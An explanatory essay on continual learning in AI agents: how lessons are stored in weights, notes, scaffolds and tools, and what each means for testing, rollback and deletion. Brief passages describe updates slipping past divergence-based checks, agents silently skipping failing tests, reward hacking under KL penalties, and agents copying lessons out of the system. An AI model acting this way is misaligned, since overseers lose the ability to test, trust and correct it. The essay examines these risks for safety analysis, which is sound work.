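# Continual learning in AI systems: the main approaches, how likely each is, and what each means for safety

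## What counts as continual learning?

Continual learning happens when an AI system's experience during deployment changes the system in a lasting way. Deployment is the period in which a system does real work, either inside the company that built it or for outside users. A new employee learns this way when she finds out which colleague approves invoices and still knows a year later. Developers freeze the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude before release, so whatever the models pick up on the job disappears unless other software stores it. Researchers disagree about whether storing it that way counts as learning. The disagreement matters in practice because many safety tests examine a system before release, and a system that keeps changing may no longer be the one that was tested.

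### How developers build and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random. During training, developers run the network on enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each next piece of text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later stage.

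After training a model, developers usually freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Because the weights no longer change, evaluators test the same model that users will receive. Some months later, the developer may collect feedback and train, test and release a new version. Between releases, conversations don't change the weights. For example, telling a model that it did a good job does nothing to the network, as *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, points out.

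Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. A model that updated on every piece of user feedback would be easy for malicious users to corrupt, and according to Transformer's article, well-meaning users could also wear away its earlier training. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model with fixed weights because if it worked yesterday, it should work today.

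A frozen model can still use new information if somebody supplies it as text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The December 2025 essay *Continual learning*, by Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, put the windows of leading models at 200,000 to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also noted that reasoning gets worse well before the window is full. Within the window, a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples or follow a correction without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

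An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. An ordinary program, called the scaffold (or, in many papers, the harness), runs the loop by sending text to the model, executing the commands in its reply and adding the results to the context window. Suppose a coding agent spends an hour discovering that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running. That discovery stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so the agent starts the database first. The next session opens with the same weights and a fresh context window, so the agent spends another hour discovering the same thing. The agent keeps the lesson only if something that outlasts the session changes, such as a file that the scaffold will load next time. Transformer's article compares the frozen model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new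 memories and tattoos clues on his own body.

### Persistent updates, and three marks of doing it well

Continual learning differs from ordinary computation because it leaves a lasting change in the system. A model can improve its answer to a hard question by trying twenty solutions and choosing the best. But *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that such a search usually leaves the system unchanged afterward.

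*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, expresses the general case in one line. Write θ for the weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, and e for the experience available for learning. An update rule U then produces the next state of the system:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

With frozen weights, θ_new equals θ and all the learning goes into s, which can hold notes, skills or records of past cases. The formula also covers changes to θ alone, or to both. It helps with some confusing cases, such as methods that alter the weights while the model reads a long input and then reset them before the next input, so the system learns nothing that lasts.

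Continual learning has no natural minimum for how long lessons must last. An agent that kept one session open through a months-long project would retain its lessons long enough for them to matter, even if the scaffold deleted everything at the end.

How well a system learns continually is a matter of degree. The research group Aether sent a draft definition of an effective continual learner to about ten AI safety researchers for the survey *Perspectives on continual learning*. Under that definition, the system undergoes persistent updates during deployment, learns efficiently from them, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

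Updating is more continual when more of the agent's experiences lead to changes and the changes come sooner. An agent that learns something from most working days updates more continually than one whose developer processes a large batch of logs twice a year. Efficiency is how much useful knowledge the agent gets from each experience. A human assistant is efficient in this sense, since they may need only one correction to stop making a mistake. Keeping a complete log is not enough for efficiency, because the log can keep growing without improving anyone's work.

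Efficiency is hard to measure. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five levels in which later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. Agents keep their notes and skills from task to task, but their weights stay frozen. The best system in its tests, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. These numbers reflect both skill at the work and learning from it, because a capable agent with no memory would presumably pass some levels too. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner measure, which is the difference between an agent's results with its accumulated memory and its results on the same tasks after a reset.

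### Catastrophic forgetting

Aether's remaining mark concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a network trains on something new. The academic field grew up around this problem. A toy network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how it happens. Task A requires *a* + *b* = 2, and training settles on *a* = 1, *b* = 1. Task B requires *a* = 3. Training on B alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, since *b* has no effect on B. The sum is now 4, so the network fails at A. Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but the examples from B contained nothing to steer training towards that solution.

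Real networks have billions of weights, and many skills depend on the same ones. The old ability suffers because the new data don't cover it, which is why mixing old examples into the new training helps. Researchers described the effect in 1989, in networks tiny by today's standards, and it still occurs in large ones.

Lessons stored as text can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put one small language model, Qwen3-8B, through three unrelated tasks in a row: using tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. It tested the model on all three tasks after each stage, and measured forgetting as the average change in the earlier tasks' scores from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. One method, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions. It raised performance on the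 finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Another method trained the weights while pulling each new version towards the previous version's answers, and it finished with all three scores at or above where they had started. The study used one small model and one order of tasks, so the methods may rank differently in larger systems. It still shows that a model with frozen weights can forget if the text that holds its lessons can be overwritten.

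Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat a continual learner as an agent that tries to earn the highest average reward over an unlimited future with limited computing power. Such an agent doesn't need to remember everything, and losing information that will never be useful again is not catastrophic. But a model fails if it forgets information it still needs. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch data on 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept arriving while earlier ones stayed in production, so a model that learned the newest at the expense of the oldest would have failed on products the factory was still making. A system can also fail by holding on to a fact after the world has changed, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls catastrophic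 memorizing. A learner has to be stable enough to keep what is still true and plastic enough to replace what is not, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that continual learning comes naturally to the human brain, while artificial networks forget quickly and drastically. Part of the explanation seems to be that the brain uses two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences fast, in patterns of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory does little damage to old ones. The neocortex changes slowly and builds up general knowledge, partly through repeated recall of recent episodes. In an AI agent, a searchable store of past sessions roughly resembles the hippocampus and the weights roughly resemble the neocortex, but most deployed agents have no regular process that carries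 lessons from the store into the weights. The comparison is also limited because a stored note reaches the model only as text to read, whereas recall in the brain partly restores the original pattern of activity.

### The dispute over the word

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for systems whose weights change. Its post excludes memory features and retrieval, in which a program searches a store of past material and adds what is relevant to the context window. On this view, ChatGPT isn't continually learning when it recalls a user's name, because it has looked the name up and its weights haven't changed. The initiative argues that the distinction matters because somebody can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that an update has put into the weights.

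The established use of the term partly supports the initiative's position. Hou and colleagues find that classical research assumes that learning happens in a dedicated training stage before deployment, that the weights carry what the system has learned, and that the updates use gradients (calculations of which way to move each weight during training). A 2018 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS went further by listing requirements, in NeurIPS's *Continual Learning*, that ruled out direct access to past tasks. This would disqualify an agent that keeps full records and searches them. But the classical definition doesn't fit the initiative's concern very well, because its textbook cases include systems that raise none of the worries about deployment, such as a laboratory network that learns ten tasks in sequence and never interacts with a user.

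Aether counts any persistent update during deployment as continual learning, wherever the system stores it, though its draft wording did not make this obvious. Every survey respondent gave the definition at least 5 out of 10, but in two comments, respondents read it as requiring weight updates, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Letta takes the broadest position. It argues in its essay that an agent is weights plus context, so two copies of one model with different contexts can behave as different agents. It concludes that agents should learn mainly through context, with weight updates added later for efficiency. Letta has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the premise is hard to deny. Academic work has also moved in this direction. *Position* (2026) argues for combining learning in context with learning in weights, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at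 Test Time?* (2026) studies the two as channels of a single process.

The initiative's point about repair is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of update, but not to treat an agent with a thousand new notes as unchanged. If the notes change what the agent does, a test from before release no longer fully describes its behavior, whether or not its weights have changed. The broad definition covers more of the changes that matter for safety, as long as one always says where each change is stored.

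Three cases bring out the differences.

| Case | Any persistent update during deployment | Weight change during live use | Classical research sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant saves a user's preference for metric units and loads it in later sessions | Yes, in a weak form | No | No |
| A developer retrains a model each month on records of its use | Depends on what "the system" is | No | Yes, if training continues from the old weights |
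| A model's weights update from live use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The monthly model is hard to classify because each released version stays fixed while people use it, but the product as a whole changes as a result of that use. Hou and colleagues treat updating deployed models in successive versions as a continual-learning problem in its own right, because each round of training can erode what earlier rounds established. The blogger nathom rejects the label in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, arguing that training next month's model on successful coding sessions would improve its general picture of the world but would not give it a running memory of its own situation. The interval between versions doesn't settle the question, since a developer who retrained daily could still test each fixed version before release, and one who retrained monthly would lose that advantage by skipping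 the test.

Live weight updating is a less clear case of continual learning than the table suggests. Letta's example is the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, which improves from user feedback. The model improves for all users at once, so no individual agent learns more about one user's project, and it learns only a narrow skill.

People who disagree about whether continual learning is "solved" are often using different standards. *Perspectives on continual learning* collects remarks by several commentators. Dean Ball, writing in February 2026, was impressed that a coding agent had noticed a data problem in an unrelated project from two months before and planned around it. He saw no reason not to call this on-the-job learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor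 would. An agent could meet Ball's standard without meeting Patel's. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets a still higher standard. He told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and learn the answer without overwriting older memories.

Letta's *Towards agents that learn* reports that by June 2026 learning through text had become a central feature of widely used coding agents, but the same passage says that language models do not reliably write notes that will help with future tasks. That is success on a yes-or-no definition but only partial success on Aether's three marks. One of Aether's respondents thought the informal definition was too loose to forecast against at all.

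## Where can a lesson be stored, and what difference does it make to safety?

Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's billing software and twelve tests fail. The agent reads the project's history and finds that all twelve check an invoice format the company dropped in March, and a maintainer confirms this. The agent has learned that failures in those twelve tests don't matter. But it will also see failures that do matter, such as in a test that checks that customers aren't charged twice. So it's important how the system stores the lesson and how broadly the agent applies it.

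### Five places that can change

Experience can change five parts of an agent: the weights, the context window, the memory bank, the scaffold and the tools. The billing lesson starts in the context window, so it is lost when the session ends unless something copies it elsewhere.

A memory bank stores material outside the model, and the scaffold loads it into later sessions. It usually holds text, such as a note about the twelve tests. It can also hold activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it reads, so that the network can reuse them without rereading the text. Training on a record of the session could put the lesson into the weights. The agent or a programmer could also change the scaffold to remove the twelve results from the test report before the model sees it. A new tool, such as a test command that skips the old-invoice folder, could do something similar, but the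 model would have to choose to call it.

*NextMem* (2026), which proposes a way to store facts as internal vectors, gives formulas that make the main difference clear. In simplified form, with θ again standing for the weights, let x be the current input and c whatever the system loads from memory. With a memory bank, the model computes

output = LLM(θ; x, c),

where c is either text or a short array of vectors. With a weight update, it computes

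output = LLM(θ + Δθ; x).

A note can influence the model only in sessions that load it, while the change Δθ is used in every computation that runs on the new weights, including those unrelated to billing.

Researchers classify these places differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats text, weights and internal states as three forms of memory, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups stored activations with weight edits. Real systems also combine them. *Route to Remember* (2026) recommends training a user's recurring knowledge into weights, keeping recent facts in a text store, and checking the weights' answers against the text. It recommends this because its weight memory lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been stored.

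A lesson can also move between places. If the developer later trains the model on sessions in which the agent followed the note, the lesson may end up in the weights, and deleting the note would then no longer remove it.

### The properties that matter for safety

Aether's essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are inscrutable and unbounded. An update is legible if a person can read and understand it, and inscrutable if people can only infer its content from how the system behaves. An update is bounded if it can move the system only a limited distance from the version the developer tested. The essay treats both properties as matters of degree. When updates are legible, a reviewer has a chance to catch a note that reads "ignore failing tests" before an agent acts on it. A bound limits the damage from mistakes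 the reviewer misses.

Restoring a snapshot, a saved version of the whole system, undoes a bad update but also discards everything the system has learned since. A developer would usually prefer to remove one lesson and keep the rest. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that only 27 offered any way to roll that state back. Aether's essay suggests avoiding part of the problem by delaying a weight update until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from. None of these methods reverses effects outside the system, such as incorrect charges to customers from faulty billing code that the agent has already released.

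An update may stay in one instance (a single running copy of the agent) or reach many. If the lesson is right, sharing it saves other instances from having to work it out themselves, but sharing also spreads mistakes, and possibly goals.

Who directs the update also matters. A maintainer might write the note, a fixed rule might trigger a summary of every session at midnight, or the agent might decide what to keep. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, distinguishes memories that users ask an agent to save from those it saves unprompted. When the agent decides, an error in one session can become an assumption in the next without anyone else checking it.

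Ding and colleagues also distinguish between stored items that the agent may use only as evidence and those it may treat as instructions. The agent can weigh a note like "These tests check the format we dropped in March" against what it sees, whereas "Skip these tests" remains an instruction even if the company brings the old format back.

### Measuring how far a system has moved

Boundedness has a formal version. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the tested system produces output y when it receives input x, and let π_t(y | x) be the same probability after t updates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how different the two are on a given input:

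D_t(x) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x)].

D_t(x) is zero when the tested and updated systems behave identically. It grows when the updated system has become unlikely to produce outputs that the tested system used to produce. We could call a system bounded if the average D_t(x) over ordinary inputs stays below a limit ε after every update. This definition applies wherever the lesson is stored, because π_t can describe the whole system, including its notes and scaffold.

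But the average can hide a large change in rare cases. Suppose the updated coding agent behaves exactly like the tested one except on one input in a million, where the double-charging test fails just before a release. On that input, the tested agent blocks the release with probability 0.99 and the updated agent with probability 0.01. The divergence there is about 4.5, using natural logarithms. Averaged over all inputs, it is about 0.0000045, so the change would pass a limit of 0.05, which is more than ten thousand times larger.

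Ordinary testing may miss the change as well. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably not reveal the failure, but ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times.

Training can find these gaps, too. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise KL divergence from a base model so that the new model won't exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme overestimates are not very rare. Under its assumptions, a model can earn arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the base model. If the reward distribution is light-tailed, a small divergence keeps the gain in reward small.

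An obvious fix is to limit the worst case. In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) keep a set of inputs, called anchors, out of training. Before accepting an update, their procedure measures the largest divergence between the old and new models on any anchor. If it exceeds the limit, the procedure takes a smaller step from the old weights towards the new ones, or rejects the update. They tested this on a small classifier that recognises human activities from smartphone sensors. Forgetting fell from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but final accuracy also fell, from 93.04% to 88.48%. Ariq and Shahid state that this is not direct evidence about language models, and that a small divergence does not imply safety.

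The billing example shows why choosing the anchors is hard. If they include the twelve out-of-date tests, the procedure will tend to block the correct lesson, because an agent that has learned it must behave differently on those inputs. If they leave out the double-charging test, the procedure may let a dangerous change through. Somebody has to decide which behaviour should stay fixed, because the divergence limit doesn't determine that.

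Small updates can also add up to a large change. Ariq and Shahid derive a bound on how much a series of accepted updates can change an agent's average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a task of H steps, an update whose divergence is at most κ in every relevant situation can change this average by at most √(Hκ/2). With ten steps and κ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 per update, so after two updates the bound allows any change. Actual drift may be much smaller, but a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss it. The developer should also compare each version with the one that passed the original tests.

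### Four questions to ask of any memory

A product description that mentions "long-term memory" leaves out most of what a safety reviewer needs to know. The reviewer should ask how the system stores and retrieves the memory, whether anyone can detach it from the model, and whether the agent must reason about it openly before acting on it.

The note about the twelve tests is a sentence in a file, so it's clear where the lesson is stored, and anyone with permission can easily remove it by deleting the file. Retrieval could still bring the note into the wrong project. If the scaffold loads the file only for the billing project, the note is used only there. But if a search program looks through all the company's notes for text that resembles the current problem, it may also retrieve the note when tests fail in the payroll project.

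Open reasoning is harder to guarantee, because the model might skip the tests without comment instead of first writing that the project notes mark them as out of date. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a memory tool for coding agents that checks how notes affect the agent's behavior. After each turn, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the turn and classifies each loaded note as one that shaped the agent's actions, one the agent violated, or one with no visible effect. The check can find violations of notes the agent never cited. But it runs in the same coding-agent software as the work it checks, so a reviewer shouldn't treat its results as independent evidence.

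### The billing lesson in four places

The lesson about the twelve tests has quite different consequences depending on where it ends up.

| Place | Who can read it | When it takes effect | Who else receives it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in a project file | Anyone with access to the file | In sessions that load the file, if the model follows it | Every agent that loads the file | Delete the note and anything written from it |
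| Stored activation | Nobody directly | When the system loads it | Other instances of the same model that share the memory bank | Delete the entry and anything derived from it |
| Weight update | Nobody directly, though testers can probe behaviour | Potentially on every input | Every session that uses the new weights | Restore a snapshot, or detach the added weights if they are separate |
| Changed scaffold | Programmers, but often not the model | At every test run, before the model sees the results | Every agent that runs on that scaffold | Reverse the change in the code |

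The note can include its reason and limits: "In the billing project, ignore failures in the old-invoices folder, because we dropped that format in March." A later reader can check whether this still holds. Coding agents already load such guidance from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that this memory is usually tied to one agent or store, so moving it to another system may take some translation. But text is easy to copy. According to Aether's essay, this may make text more dangerous than weights in one respect, since an agent could copy its lessons elsewhere without having to steal the model.

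If a system made a stored activation from a known passage, as some methods do, a reviewer can at least read the passage. But the reviewer can't tell by looking at the numbers in the activation whether they preserve the words "in the billing project".

That limit is even easier to lose in a weight update. Training on the session makes the agent more likely to repeat the behaviour that succeeded, which was carrying on despite failing tests. Whether the change stays confined to billing depends on what else is in the training data and how the network generalises. Nothing in the weights marks where the lesson stops applying. If the developer notices a problem after three hundred further lessons have gone into the same weights, restoring the snapshot from before the mistake loses all of them. None of the weight-based methods that Ding and colleagues reviewed could trace a behaviour to the update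 that caused it and reverse that update without replaying the training history.

A programmer can read the changed line in the scaffold and undo it in a minute, but the model may not know the line exists. If the company starts using the old invoice format again for one large customer in September, an agent that reads the note may notice that the reason for it no longer holds. An agent on the changed scaffold never sees the twelve failures, so it has nothing to reconsider. For this lesson, I would worry more about a forgotten filter in the scaffold than about a dated note, even though a programmer can easily read both.

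### Why "text or weights" can mislead

People often use "text" as shorthand for safe memory and "weights" as shorthand for dangerous memory, with good reason. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes memory made of explicit units, such as text, as typically transparent and easy to edit. Ding and colleagues make much the same point about repair as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and add that only the written lesson can be attributed to a source. Both points hold for a single note.

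A year's worth of notes can be too much for people to read. Suppose a company runs a hundred agents, each of which writes fifty 100-word notes every working day. After 250 working days, it has 125 million words, which would take more than 8,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The company could search the notes or have another model summarise them, but its reviewers would then depend on what the search or summary included. Some stores aren't open to inspection at all. *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may remain hidden from them.

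Deletion gets harder as well, because agents write new notes from old ones. In a test reported by *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also found that one version of mem0, a widely used memory layer, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) notes that summaries, cached outputs and skills can stay in use after someone corrects or removes their source.

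Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether agents could still reveal a secret after the original record was deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret, had the system write a summary, and then deleted the record. A single question recovered the secret from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never revealed it. The summary copied its sources word for word, so this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary summaries leak. But in another experiment, only separate pieces of the secret and a rule for combining them survived, and three models still reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases. Recovery stopped in the tested settings when the system removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record. That required a complete log of which records each summary drew on, which a real company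 may not have.

Asking the agent to forget a lesson is no substitute for deleting it directly. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that language models with external memory failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have forgotten it. A lesson can also have effects after its text is gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between content that remains readable, leftover influence on decisions, and material that someone could use to reconstruct the content. In the billing project, the note might be gone while a skill written from it still leads the agent to skip the tests.

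Lessons stored in weights can be easier to handle than the shorthand suggests. A developer can freeze the main model and train an adapter, a small added set of weights, on the billing work alone. Ding and colleagues describe PEAM, which keeps separate adapters for different categories of skill so that a bad update stays inside one module. Nobody can read the billing adapter, but the developer can remove the lesson from the model by deleting one file, without searching for paraphrases. This works only if the developer has kept the adapter separate and hasn't trained anything else on its outputs.

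Freezing a model's weights doesn't limit how far the system's behaviour can change. A long file of instructions in memory may move the agent further from its tested behaviour than training a small adapter would, although deleting the memory restores the tested model.

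## How do agents learn by writing notes, skills and code?

An agent whose model has frozen weights can learn by writing notes, skills (instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached), or new code for its own tools and scaffold. All three follow much the same cycle, in which the agent acts, receives feedback, writes and stores a lesson, retrieves and applies it when it seems relevant, and later revises or deletes it.

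### One lesson, from mistake to rule

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put an agent through this cycle in a simulated bank from the τ-bench benchmark. A second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent isn't given the bank's rules, so it has to search about 700 policy documents for them. It succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

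Suppose a customer who travels a lot wants a credit card with no annual fee, and the agent signs her up for the wrong one. The agent learns of its mistake only after the conversation ends. In one version of the experiment, it learns only whether it succeeded. In another, it also sees the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

A prompt then instructs the agent to write a lesson. If the agent has the correct actions, it must write a rule that names the customer's situation and the action to take, with product names and amounts copied exactly. For example, a rule might be "When a frequent traveller wants a card with no annual fee and turns down the cashback card, apply for the travel card." A program rejects the rule if an important detail is missing. If the agent has failed and has only the verdict, it can't tell what would have worked, so the prompt instructs it to record what to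 avoid and not to guess at the answer.

The memory system, Spark, stores the rule with a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. Spark rejects notes that look malicious or useless and merges duplicates. The agent can't save anything mid-conversation, so it can't store a confident mistake before discovering the error.

When a similar customer appears, the agent finds the rule only if it chooses to search its memory. The customer's first message comes with a reminder to search, and to follow any verified rule the agent finds or state why the rule doesn't apply. Afterwards, the agent rates the notes it retrieved, and Spark uses the ratings to rank them in later searches. The agent isn't allowed to weaken a verified rule on its own judgement. If two similar situations need different actions, it can combine the two rules into one, with a branch for each situation.

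### Getting the right lesson into the context window

Many memory systems search by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each note when it saves the note. When the agent searches, the system computes another for the query and ranks the notes by how closely they match it, usually with a measure called cosine similarity. For a query q and a note d,

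similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The top part multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom part corrects for the lists' size. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has a simple meaning. A simplified embedding might have just three, which measure how much a text concerns tests, invoices and payroll. Suppose an agent asks why the payroll tests are failing, and the query's embedding is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The billing project's note about ignoring failures in the old invoice tests has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), so its similarity to the query is 0.64. Another note explains the real cause of the failures, which is that payroll needs an up-to-date tax table. Its embedding is (0, 0, 1), so its similarity is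 0.60. If the system returns only the best match, the agent gets the wrong note. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same things, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a note's lesson applies.

Search by shared words works well for exact product names, but it can miss a note that describes the same problem in other words. With either search method, newer notes can also outrank a good older one as the store grows, so the agent no longer finds it even though it still exists. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

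The scaffold loads instruction files at the start of every session, so their lessons always reach the model without a search. But they also take up context in every session, including the many where they aren't needed.

An agent that uses skill files loads a skill's full instructions only when it needs them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with just each skill's name, description and file location. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* calls this approach progressive disclosure. It lets an agent have many skills available without filling its context window, but the agent may not open the skill it needs if the description is vague.

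### Memory in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses all of these except search by embeddings, at least in the memory features described in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* as of June 2026. Users write CLAUDE.md files with standing instructions, such as which command runs the tests. By default, Claude also writes notes on things it predicts will be useful later. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's index of these notes into every session, and Claude opens the more detailed files as needed.

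Users can read, edit or delete all of these files, but Claude may not follow them. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because Claude follows long files less reliably. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a user has to set up a hook, which is a command that the scaffold runs at a fixed point. A written rule such as "never delete customer records" is therefore weaker protection than a program that blocks the deletion.

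Codex has memories too, but they are off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to use AGENTS.md or other project documents for rules that must always apply, and to treat memories as a helpful extra.

ChatGPT's memory is mostly about the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out, and the list of sources under a response may not show everything that shaped it. To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any other copies. This memory is much harder to inspect than a folder of notes that a user can open.

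### How much did the banking agents improve?

Tablan and colleagues had an agent attempt 97 banking tasks once in each of four rounds, starting with an empty memory. A comparison agent could search the same policy documents but kept nothing between rounds. The researchers tested Mistral Large, which companies can run on their own computers, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the average success rate over all four rounds.

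| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes written from verdicts alone | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Notes written from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Finished notes written by the other model | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections in memory, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with 5 when it had only verdicts. The gain grew over the rounds, as expected if it came from memory. In the first round, with little in memory, the agent that received corrections solved 9 tasks and the agent without memory solved 6. By the fourth round, the agent with corrections was solving 23, while the agent without memory was solving about as many as in the first.

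The setup favoured the agent, though, because the same tasks came back each time, the corrections contained the exact answers, and the feedback was never wrong. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and all three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark. They argue that the agent wasn't just looking up old answers, since the customer behaved differently in each conversation and the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. That is a fair reply, but the experiment still measures how well an agent handles recurring cases and doesn't show that it can handle a new kind of case.

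In the fourth round, Mistral Large still failed 74 tasks, despite having already received the correct actions for each at least once. Receiving the answer was evidently not enough, because the agent also had to write it down usefully, find it again, recognise the situation and carry out the steps. The steps themselves are hard. Even with the relevant policy documents in the prompt, the best models solve only about 40% of these tasks.

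Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, partly because Sonnet's notes were complete from the start, while Mistral's own memory began empty. But even in the last round, Mistral solved 24% of tasks with its own notes, compared with an average of 29% with Sonnet's. A stronger model may therefore write more useful notes, although each condition was run only once, which is weak evidence for a gap of that size. The result shows that a model can use written lessons from another developer's model, whereas a weight update would be difficult to transfer in this way.

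### A useful lesson in the wrong place

A lesson that helps with one kind of task can make an agent worse at others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that repairs short programs from nine families, each with its own kind of error, such as mishandled boundary values or items in the wrong order. In each of twelve rounds, the agent attempted four repairs, and then an editor running on the same frozen model proposed a new skill of at most 360 characters. The system kept the skill only if it passed a set of tests.

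In eight runs, the system accepted a skill for boundary errors in the first round and no others after that. When the agent used this skill for every repair, its score on boundary errors rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on programs with missing values fell by 0.46. Its average score over the whole run was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned. When the researchers applied the same skills only to boundary errors, the average rose to 0.816.

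The tests didn't catch the problem because they compared the old and new skills only on families the agent had already met, and in the first round it had met only one. A released product has the same difficulty with any kind of work its users haven't yet requested.

Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 longer comparisons with the families in different orders. The agent with a separate skill for each family averaged 0.848, compared with 0.785 for the agent with one shared skill and 0.793 for the agent that never learned. It accepted 63 skills, and none lowered its next score. But the researchers had told the system which family each program belonged to. When the system had to identify the family itself, the average fell to 0.810, and 14 of the 46 skills it accepted made the agent worse at some other family.

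An agent can do worse with the wrong skill than with no skill. In the final tests, the agent scored 0.862 with the right skill, 0.764 with its original instructions, and 0.686 when the researchers deliberately gave it the skill for another family.

The benefit also depended on how much room the model had to improve. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without learning anything. Separate skills raised its score only to 0.914, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

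### Deciding what to record

An agent that records everything will also record false lessons drawn from coincidences. For example, if it restarts a server just as an unrelated network fault clears up, it may record that restarting the server fixes network faults, and later agents that retrieve the note will waste time on restarts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this memory pollution. But if the agent records too little, it loses evidence it can't recover later. It also has to decide what to record when the value of a note may not become clear until many tasks later.

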